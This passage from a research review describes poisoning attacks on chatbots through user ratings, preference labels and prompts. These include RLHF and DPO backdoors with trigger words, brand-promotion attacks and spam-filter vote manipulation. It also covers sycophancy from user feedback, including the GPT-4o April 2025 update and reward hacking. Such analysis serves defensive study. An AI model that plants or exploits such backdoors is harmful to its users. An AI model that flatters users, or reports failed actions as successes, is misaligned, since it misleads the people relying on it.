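People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared answers, so the open-ended tests are closer to normal use. In these tests, with the standard 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's coding answers contained the insecure setting. But false claims about animals or financial news mostly failed to appear, even when 40% of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned, and the model went back to answering as it had before. False claims appeared in a noticeable share of answers, 16%, only in a preliminary experiment where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned.

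GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each open-ended answer for repeating the planted claim (weight 0.7) and for subtler signs of influence (weight 0.3). An answer counted as poisoned if its weighted score reached 0.4, so subtle signs alone were never enough. For code, the team checked directly for the insecure setting.

For the open-ended tests, the team also cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once, to prevent the model from collapsing. The gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended results may therefore partly reflect this change in training.

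Hilel and colleagues attribute the difference between the code and fact results to what the model had already learned. The model could already write both the secure and the insecure request, so the ratings only had to change how often it chose each. A wag was new, and the model already tended to treat it as unreal. If this explanation is right, poisoning through ratings is better suited to changing defaults than to planting facts. For instance, it might be easy to make a model that already recommends several products favour one of them, though the experiments did not test this.

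The team repeated the experiment on invented animals with DPO, again using 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and got weaker results. They report false choices in "11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which could mean a rate of 11% or a rise of 11 percentage points. Even a rise of 11 points would raise the rate of false choices only from 5% to 16%, compared with 51% or 65% with KTO. The false claims appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

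The researchers call these effects comparable to KTO's, and the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* on the ICLR website describes the vulnerability as not specific to one loss function. The results support only the narrower claim that the attack has some effect under both methods. The researchers kept DPO's settings as close as possible to KTO's, so better-tuned settings might change the comparison.

### From the experiment to a live product

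In the experiments, a script assembled the training records and assigned the ratings in place of real users, so every poisoned rating supported the attacker's goal. Each result came from a single round of training. In a product, attackers would not know which of their ratings the developer used or when the next update was due. The developer might also screen accounts and prompts before training. Hilel and colleagues used open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, though they contacted major providers about the problem.

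A separate reward model, like the one in Meta's heart experiment, would add an obstacle for attackers that KTO and DPO lack. The reward model would have to learn to score the false claim higher, and the policy would then have to produce the claim during training to receive that score.

The experiments also do not show what happens over many updates. The effect may fade unless the attacker keeps supplying ratings, especially if the developer discards old ones. Once a planted claim begins to appear in other people's conversations, honest users may also downvote it if they recognize it as false. Many would not notice insecure code, because the program still works.

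### Poisoning through prompts alone

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack that uses no user ratings. It assumes that a company collects users' prompts, has its model answer them during training, and scores the answers with a reward model. The attacker can influence only which prompts the model trains on.

The attack relied on errors in the reward model. Chen and colleagues used small text classifiers as reward models, most of which gave high scores to text they classified as non-toxic. Like any classifier, they made mistakes and gave some toxic responses high scores. The researchers looked for prompts that led to such responses and contained a chosen trigger word, such as a politician's name. When the policy trained on these prompts, the reward model itself reinforced the toxic responses, and the policy learned to associate them with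 the trigger.

The team compared prompts selected from existing text with prompts optimized by an algorithm to make a toxic response more likely. They tested each trained model on 700 toxic Wikipedia comments, with and without the trigger word, and had a separate classifier score the responses for toxicity. The table shows how much the trigger raised the average score for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta.

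| Share of poisoned prompts | Increase with selected prompts | Increase with optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.5% | 226.9% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 157.4% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 56.4% |

In the headline result, the toxicity score rose from 0.078 to 0.254, an increase of 226.9%, when 1% of the prompts were poisoned. With 5% poisoned, the increase was less than a sixth as large. If the poisoned prompts were the main cause of the differences, the effect should grow more or less steadily with their number, so the erratic pattern suggests that chance played a large part.

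Results on three smaller models, open replicas of GPT-3, are more consistent for the optimized prompts. Chen and colleagues trained each model on two datasets, which gives six comparisons with a model trained on clean data. When the trigger was present, the optimized prompts led to more toxic responses in all six comparisons, by between 0.02 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The selected prompts increased toxicity in four of the six. In one comparison, randomly chosen sentences containing the trigger raised toxicity more than either attack did.

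The researchers estimate that two to ten attackers could supply 1% of the prompts, or 40 to 200 prompts. They based this on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, whose users contributed about 38 prompts each to training sets of 4,000 to 20,000. Reaching the same share on a service that samples from millions of users would take far more attackers, but the number of prompts may matter more than the share here too.

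The evidence is thus weaker than the headline figure suggests, but the attack does show that users' prompts are a separate route for poisoning. Removing a chatbot's rating buttons would not block this route, because prompts would still determine which situations the policy trains on.

### False "not spam" reports in Gmail

Spam filters have faced hostile feedback for much longer than chatbots have. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Google's filter learned from users' clicks on two buttons, "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". These clicks, together with automatic classification, determined each sender's reputation, and the filter sent messages from senders with very low reputations to the spam folder. The clicks also supplied training data for a system that learned new filtering rules.

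Honest "Not Spam" clicks were scarce because many users rarely checked their spam folders. As with Meta's hearts, scarcity gives each false click more influence. Google could not ignore the buttons or update the filter slowly, because a spam campaign could change its content and sources from hour to hour. Taylor and colleagues also report that spammers automatically created thousands of accounts. They got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, by sending the images to people to solve.

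In laboratory work, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had found that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another learning spam filter, useless. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) then documented attacks on a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked email accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let them keep sending from the same addresses for longer. In four months of voting data, the researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts that hijackers might have controlled, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

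Google faced the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 but does not say whether any of them worked. Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti had already reported in *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* that the service had more than 900 million users and handled hundreds of billions of messages a week, so the volume of honest feedback evidently did not discourage the spammers.

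People may do this for reasons other than money. Bursztein also describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

Poisoning a chatbot is harder than misleading a spam filter in some respects. A spammer writes the whole message and supplies its label, and can send mail to a test account to see whether it gets through. A chatbot user controls only the prompt and the rating, and may wait weeks for an update and not know whether it used their ratings. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product might still think it worth trying, since ratings cost almost nothing.

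### Confirmed cases

None of these works reports a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a production language model through user feedback. The closest evidence is from Han and colleagues, who described some of the feedback on Meta's chatbot as adversarial. Hostile ratings therefore reach production data, but this does not show that anyone has used them to plant a lasting behaviour.

The lack of a published case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Outsiders cannot inspect the ratings that companies train on, and a planted claim can look like an ordinary mistake. Even before any poisoning, the model in Hilel and colleagues' experiments preferred fake financial headlines in about a third of the questions. To confirm a case, a developer would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to particular ratings, and show that the people who gave them had acted on purpose.

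## How corrupted preferences work through a reward model, and how many it takes

When a developer trains a separate reward model, a false preference changes the chatbot in two steps. First, the reward model learns to overrate some feature of a response, such as its length or a brand name. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce more responses with that feature. Researchers have tested both steps since 2023, mostly by altering public preference datasets rather than collecting feedback from live users. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 are dated, because their models had at most 13 billion parameters and were far less capable than current chatbots, but they remain the main evidence on how the two steps interact.

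In these experiments, a small number of false preferences was enough to corrupt the reward model. The results differ on how easily the corruption reaches the policy, and researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs a certain number of false preferences or a certain share of the dataset.

### Why a small error in the reward model can grow

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses that people have already compared, counting how often it scores the preferred response higher. A small error barely changes the result. Suppose the reward model scores any response that names a certain brand 0.2 points too high. If two responses would otherwise be tied, the Bradley-Terry rule then gives a 55% preference for the one that names the brand.

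A small error in the reward model can have a much larger effect on the policy. At the optimum with a fixed reference model, a reward advantage of 0.2 with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^(0.2/0.05) = e^4, or about 55. A brand that appeared in 1% of responses would then appear in 36%. The policy shifts this far over many updates, without any increase in the reward model's error.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the same contrast in an experiment on answer length. The researchers used a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons in which annotators had judged which of two answers was less harmful. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the labels so that longer answers appeared to be preferred. They trained a reward model on the altered data, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement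 learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

A reward model trained on clean data scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%, so on these pairs poisoning had only removed the bias against long answers. The policy's average answer still grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of its answers were longer than those of a model trained on clean data. Using the same method to favour exclamation marks raised their frequency in the model's responses from 1.7% to 76%.

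Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Their trigger was a question beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 70.15% of prompts with the trigger and 54.37% of prompts without it. Average length rose by 24% with the trigger and by 14% without it, so the poisoning also affected answers to ordinary prompts.

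This attacker had far more power than a user who rates their own conversations, because RankPoison searches the whole dataset for the labels whose reversal will most strongly teach a preference for longer answers while doing the least damage to safety. When the team instead reversed labels at random among pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, only 57% of the policy's answers were longer than the clean model's. The attack also reduced safety, despite the claim that it preserves it. In the backdoor version, harmful answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

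### Best-of-Venom: making a model promote or attack a name

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether false preferences could make a model mention a chosen company or group favorably or unfavorably. It covered 24 combinations of two sentiments, two datasets and six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. One dataset held 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes, and the other held 44,000 comparisons by annotators.

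The attacker in this study adds new comparisons but does not control how the developer uses them. Google's PaLM 2 language model wrote replies like the ones people had preferred, except that they mentioned the target. Most of the added pairs ranked such a reply above one that people had rejected. Other pairs taught the reward model to reject mentions with the wrong sentiment. The team added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit data (1% of its size) and 2,000 to the annotators' data (4.6%).

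The poisoned reward models scored the planted reply above the one people had originally preferred in 80.4% to 95.2% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

On the annotators' data, poisoning raised the rate at which the reward model favoured the planted replies from 22% to 88%. On the Reddit data, it raised the rate from 65% to 90%, so much of that 90% probably reflects how well PaLM 2's replies scored without poisoning.

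For the policy's training, the team used a method called best-of-N, in which the policy trains on the highest-scoring of its 32 replies to each prompt. This kind of search finds rare features quickly. If 1% of replies mention a brand, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is

1 − 0.99^32 ≈ 28%

If the reward model always gave the top rank to a reply that mentions the brand, 28% of the next training examples would mention it. If the policy then reproduced that rate, nearly every set of 32 replies in the following round would contain at least one mention. This is the fastest growth the method allows, and real growth would be slower because reward models and policies are less consistent.

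The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations, meaning that mentions with the intended sentiment tended to increase and appeared in replies to at least 10% of test prompts after three rounds. Positive mentions reached at least 95% in ten of twelve combinations. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five combinations they stayed at or below 3%. These percentages count the reply that the reward model ranked highest for each prompt. A user who receives a single, unranked reply might see the target less often.

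The false comparisons were only part of the attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues also added the planted replies to the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good replies, so the policy already mentioned the target before reinforcement learning began. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model mentioned the target with the intended sentiment in more than 5.3% of its replies. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that at least one of 32 replies contains such a mention for the reward model to select.

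The team also had a clean reward model rank the poisoned policy's replies. The reward model chose few replies that mentioned the target until most of them did. An attacker who can corrupt only the comparisons therefore depends on the policy mentioning the target on its own.

Each combination used the same reward model in all three rounds, and the attacker added nothing after the first round. The growth therefore came from repeated search against the same error in the reward model. In a live feedback loop, users would also react to each new version, and their reactions could strengthen the error or correct it.

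### A corrupted reward model with an almost unchanged policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger word that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker is an annotator who adds the trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. They simulated this by editing about 42,500 comparisons Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

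Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 examples, reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 75% to 44%, so it scored the harmful response higher more than half the time. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed the same.

The policy was much harder to change. After training with PPO, the trigger worked reliably only when the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the data, or about 2,100 examples. Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF was "surprisingly robust" to their attack. They suggest that because RLHF is designed to cope with disagreement among annotators, it also copes with some false labels. They also point out that the attacker can no longer choose or label responses during the policy's training.

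The rarity of the trigger word probably explains part of the resistance. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one training prompt in 200 contains it, so the policy has few chances to try a harmful response and get a high score for it. In the Best-of-Venom experiments, a mention of the target could get a high score on any prompt, which gave the policy far more chances to find the reward error.

Two changes made the backdoor work with 3% of the data poisoned. One was training the policy for two passes over the prompts instead of one. The other was restricting the attack to a single topic, murder, although the trigger then had little effect on other topics. Wang and colleagues also found that longer PPO training made their models more vulnerable. A test after one short training run can therefore underestimate the reward model's effect on a policy that trains against it for longer.

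The 5% figure also comes from a setup that favours the attacker, because Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy. If a developer used separate prompts for the policy, the trigger might never appear during reinforcement learning, and the policy might never learn to respond to it. The responses in the dataset also came from other models, and the researchers warn that an attack might develop differently if the developer collected new comparisons during training. Feedback loops do collect new data, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to them and could be too high or too low.

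### Why DPO is still exposed

DPO uses no separate reward model, so a false preference affects the policy directly, in a single stage of training. The policy learns from the responses in the dataset and does not generate new ones to score, so DPO also lacks the search that can amplify a reward model's error.

Each comparison pulls on the policy with a weight of

sigmoid(s_rejected − s_preferred)

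where s is DPO's implicit score for a response, β times its change in log-probability from the reference model. Suppose the policy already favours a safe response over a harmful one by three points. A correct label then has a weight of 0.05, because there is little left to learn. A reversed label has a weight of 0.95, so it initially pulls about 20 times as hard. A false label on a clear-cut case therefore has more effect than one on a close call.

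Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, based an attack on this property. Like Rando and Tramèr, they used the Anthropic comparisons and combined a trigger with reversed labels. To choose which examples to poison, they first trained a clean model with DPO and then picked the pairs it separated most clearly. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful responses, whereas attacks on PPO needed at least 4%, a figure taken from Rando and Tramèr's work rather than from a new experiment.

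The comparison is misleading about DPO because the 0.5% figure depends on carefully choosing which examples to poison. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' responses from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 with 0.5% of examples carefully chosen and poisoned, and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. With 0.5% poisoned at random, it scored only 2.26, about the same as with 0.1%. Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned random examples, so the like-for-like figure is roughly 4% to 5% for both methods.

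Choosing which examples to poison seems to help an attacker less against a reward model than against DPO. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most clear-cut cases, their reward models responded much as they did to random poisoning. Reward models train with the same kind of weighting as DPO, so the weighting alone cannot explain the difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two-stage structure offers some protection, but they did not test this.

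Choosing the examples requires a copy of the target model, or something close to it, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The most influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, two other open models, which shared 22% of their top examples with each other. Without a trigger, the attack needed much more poisoned data. Even with chosen examples, the team had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of random poisoning at 50%, which they call impractical.

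| Experiment | What the attacker changed | Method | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels selected from the whole dataset | Reward model and PPO | 5% | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added comparisons and fine-tuning examples | Reward model and best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% of comparisons | Success in 18 of 24 combinations |
| Rando and Tramèr | Triggers and labels on random examples | Reward model and PPO | 5% | Trigger produced harmful responses |
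| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Triggers and labels on chosen examples | DPO | 0.5% | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Triggers and labels on random examples | DPO | 4% | Harmfulness of 3.43 out of 5 |

### Share or absolute number

A large dataset gives more protection if an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons than if a fixed number is enough. In a dataset of one million comparisons, 5% would be 50,000, whereas the roughly 2,100 false comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed would be only 0.2%.

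Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. Two passes over data with 3% poisoning expose the policy to as many poisoned prompts as one pass at 6% would, but they produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. This evidence is thin because repeating an example differs from adding a new one. The dataset also stayed the same size, so the share and the number rose together in the other experiments.

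Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in supervised fine-tuning. The team tested neither reward models nor reinforcement learning on preferences, so their result may not hold for user feedback. The closest test on ratings is by Hilel and colleagues, but their figure of 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 is in doubt.

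A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose m honest comparisons and k false ones concern the same choice between two kinds of response, and that all the honest ones go one way and all the false ones the other. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the score gap that fits them best is

ln(m/k)

If 1,000 honest comparisons and 50 false ones all concern the same choice, the reward model scores the honest option ln(1000/50) = 3.0 points higher. But if only 10 of the 1,000 honest comparisons concern that choice, the gap is ln(10/50) = −1.6, and the reward model favours the false option 83% of the time. The poisoned share of the dataset is the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer honest comparisons to offset the false ones.

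If a dataset grows through comparisons on other subjects, the attacker's 50 examples remain as effective. If it grows through honest comparisons on the same choice, the attacker has to add examples in proportion. A secret trigger is an extreme example of the first case, because honest data never contains it. This fits Souly and colleagues' result and the ease with which 212 examples corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. Making a model more harmful in general is an example of the second, because nearly every honest comparison about safety opposes it. This fits the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed without a trigger.

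During reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to respond to a trigger only from prompts that contain it. If the training prompts are a random sample of users' prompts, the share of them that contain the trigger determines how often the policy can learn from it. The absolute number of false preferences might then determine whether the reward model goes wrong, while the share of prompts with the trigger determines how quickly the policy learns to respond to it. No experiment has tested this directly by holding the number of false preferences fixed, enlarging the honest dataset and measuring both stages.

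### Attackers who react to the learner

Theorists have studied a more direct attack, in which someone changes the reward itself after each action. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that keeps a table of estimated long-term values, one for each action in each situation, or state. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries a random one. The attacker can see the table and wants the learner to adopt particular actions in a few chosen states.

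A non-adaptive attacker decides in advance how to change the reward for each action in each state. The plan works only once the learner has visited the states that matter, which may happen only by chance. If reaching them takes n lucky moves in a row, each with a probability of one half, the learner needs about 2^n attempts on average, or about 1,000 for ten moves and a million for twenty.

An adaptive attacker watches the table and rewards each move towards a target state. Once the learner has adopted the wanted action there, the attacker leads it to the next target without disturbing what it has already learned. Zhang and colleagues proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that number. The proof assumes that there are few targets and that the attacker can make large changes to the reward.

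In an example with a corridor of five states, the learner's values disagreed with the attacker's goal for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the non-adaptive attack and about 30 under the adaptive one. Adaptation alone does not explain the gap, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the non-adaptive one by only 0.2. The exponential result is an upper limit on the time one particular non-adaptive attack takes, and a better non-adaptive attack might be faster.

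Below a certain size, no change to the rewards can succeed in the long run. Let G be the largest loss of long-term value that the attacker's choice would cause in any target state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much the learner values later rewards. The attacker must be able to change each reward by at least

(1 − γ) × G / 2

With γ = 0.9 and G = 1, this is 0.05. The more clearly the honest reward separates good actions from bad ones, the more an attacker has to change it.

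The analogy with a chatbot is loose. Users cannot see a model's internal values, and they influence its reward only through ratings that the developer averages and filters. But they can talk to each new version to see how it has changed, and with a loop as fast as Cursor's they could do so several times a day. Nobody has shown that this gives them the advantage that Zhang and colleagues proved for an attacker who sees everything.

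### When an attack is impossible or too expensive

An attacker might eventually be able to stop altering rewards. If the learner settles on the behaviour the attacker wants, no more changes are needed, and the average alteration per round falls towards zero. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out when this can happen in linear decision problems, where rewards and the chances of moving between states are weighted sums of known features.

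Their test checks whether false rewards can make every alternative to the attacker's chosen actions worse by some margin while leaving the reward for those actions unchanged. If they can, the attacker needs to corrupt rewards only when the learner chooses an alternative, which a competent learner does less and less often. If they cannot, the problem is intrinsically robust. Against at least one standard learner, the attacker must then keep corrupting rewards without slowing down, so the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

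An attacker can't make a reward model learn a reward that it is too simple to represent. For example, if the reward is a linear function of answer length alone, an attacker can make the longest or the shortest answers score best, but not those of medium length, because a straight line is highest at one end. A curved function could peak in the middle, which would remove this protection. Large language models can represent very complicated patterns, so this protection may be rare in them.

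Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked their test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. Where the test predicted that an attack would work, the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted robustness, the attack failed to impose that behaviour in 88% to 93% of cases. The tasks are not naturally linear, so the researchers trained a model to produce a linear approximation of each one. Different training runs could put the same task in different categories, so the test describes the approximation at least as much as the task.

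Two other studies deal with preference data collected in advance. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds comparisons to an existing dataset to make the learner adopt a complete target policy. The number needed depends on the size of the dataset and on how far the target is from what the learner would otherwise do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) take this result to mean that the attacker's data must grow in proportion to the original dataset (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*).

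That appears to support the view that the share of corrupted data matters, but the theory concerns an attacker who wants to install a complete target policy. Such an attacker has to overcome honest comparisons across the whole range of the model's behaviour, whereas almost no honest comparisons count against a single planted trigger. The theory can therefore hold for replacing a policy while Souly and colleagues are right about adding a backdoor.

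Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with RLHF. Their results suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO keeps the policy near that model, compared with RLHF. This conflicts with the idea that DPO is generally easier to poison.

Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. They used a simplified form of DPO in which the policy's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a given label then changes the gradient of the training loss by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker has to find a set of reversals that together make the gradient zero at the policy the attacker wants, so that training settles there.

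Let g be the size of the slope at the target before the attack. With features of limited size, one reversal can change the slope by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

g / (2β)

reversals. If g is 10 and β is 0.1, that is 50. The loss adds up over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar data roughly doubles g and with it the minimum number of reversals.

Fifty reversals are enough only if they all push in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to 100 times a single push if they share a direction, but to only ten times if they are at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use this fact to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach its target. A dataset of varied comparisons is therefore somewhat harder to attack than one with many near-identical comparisons.

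The team tested its methods on small samples of the Reddit comparisons. In one test, the researchers reversed 7 of 50 labels to create a target policy, and their algorithms identified exactly those seven. The design favored success, because creating the target this way guaranteed that a solution existed. The result confirms the mathematics but does not show how many labels it would take to change a chatbot.

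The impossibility conditions apply more widely than the attacks do, because they assume an attacker who knows the whole dataset and can reverse any labels. If an attack is impossible for that attacker, it is also impossible for a user who knows less and controls fewer labels. But the conditions apply to a real chatbot only as far as the simplified model describes it, and language models change their internal features as they train.

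## Drift towards pleasing users, without an attacker

Most people who rate a chatbot's answers have no hidden purpose, but their ratings can still contaminate training. This is because people rate an answer by how it looks at that moment, while the developer wants answers that are true and that the user will still value a month later. Many users err in the same way, so the errors add up from one update to the next.

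### Why honest ratings mislead

People like to be agreed with, so someone who has all but decided to quit a job will probably rate a chatbot's encouragement above a list of risks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify this taste for validation as one source of faulty ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Users also give ratings within minutes, while a bad decision can take months to go wrong. And they cannot see everything the model did. If an assistant tries to book a flight, gets an error message and reports success, the user sees only the report and sincerely gives a thumbs-up, which they would withdraw if they knew the booking had failed.

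Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or let it decide what they should do in personal matters. Each kind got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation.

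Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its judgements, which they often seemed to regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still held it. Ratings reflected the harm only when users had noticed it before rating.

The study is observational, so it cannot show that the risky behaviour caused the good ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who seek validation may also give higher ratings in general.

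### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A post on 2 May described the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

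Two changes that are harmless separately can make training favour flattery when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a plain one, and the ratings signal scores it 1 point above. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.3 and keeps the primary signal's weight at 1, the flattering reply ends up 0.2 points behind. If the developer instead leaves the ratings out and halves the primary signal's weight, the flattering reply is 0.25 points behind. Making both changes puts it 0.05 points ahead, so training favours flattery even though separate tests of the two changes would have found nothing wrong.

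How much of the shift came from the ratings is uncertain. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams identified a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own post, which it called an early assessment, attributes the shift to more than one cause. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model without the ratings signal would help to show how much the ratings contributed, but neither account describes such a test.

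User preferences had probably shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in its training said the model had learned from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so these tests evidently don't measure what user preferences change.

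### Why the checks approved the update

The update passed most of its checks. OpenAI's offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred the updated model, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

The A/B test was very unlikely to detect the shift towards flattery, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures partly reflected how much the model pleased users, which OpenAI had partly trained it to do. Up to a point, more flattery would have improved the results.

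The test was a second way for user preferences to influence the product. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. HH then won the A/B test. Choosing the version users like best is also optimization, and it would continue even if the developer removed every rating from the training data.

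OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI went ahead because the measurements were good.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Research on related problems was under way but was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a method was already available.

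By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. The company later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results were good.

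### How the size of a step affects discovery

Users complained about HH right away. They had used the previous version the day before, so the contrast was plain without any statistics.

The previous version, which OpenAI had released in late March under the internal name GG, also had problems. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. After the April release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI still went back to GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

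The influx of emails in March prompted an internal inquiry, while complaints about the April update led OpenAI to reverse it within days. The most likely reason for the difference is that the April update was a larger change than the March one, though OpenAI has published no measurement of either. The rollback removed only the April update, the change that people had noticed. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

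Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show why a shift towards pleasing users matters if it lasts for months, but they do not show which model version or training signal contributed to any one of them.

Dividing a change into smaller steps also makes it much harder to measure. Suppose flattery rises from 10% to 30% of responses. A test that counts flattering responses needs about 60 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the rise happens in ten steps of two percentage points, the test needs about 3,800 responses from each version to detect the first step. OpenAI had no such count in April, so it depended on people noticing a contrast between versions, which is much smaller when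 the change is gradual.

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues trained a moderate and an aggressive model to attract hearts. When they read through responses from both, they saw reward hacking only in the aggressive model. But the share of the moderate model's responses containing "bye" had already risen from 0.72% to 2.0%. In log-odds, that increase was about three-quarters of the aggressive model's.

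### Training again and again on simulated ratings

The GPT-4o case is a single update with several causes. Williams and colleagues ran the whole feedback loop under controlled conditions, using language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already been through safety training.

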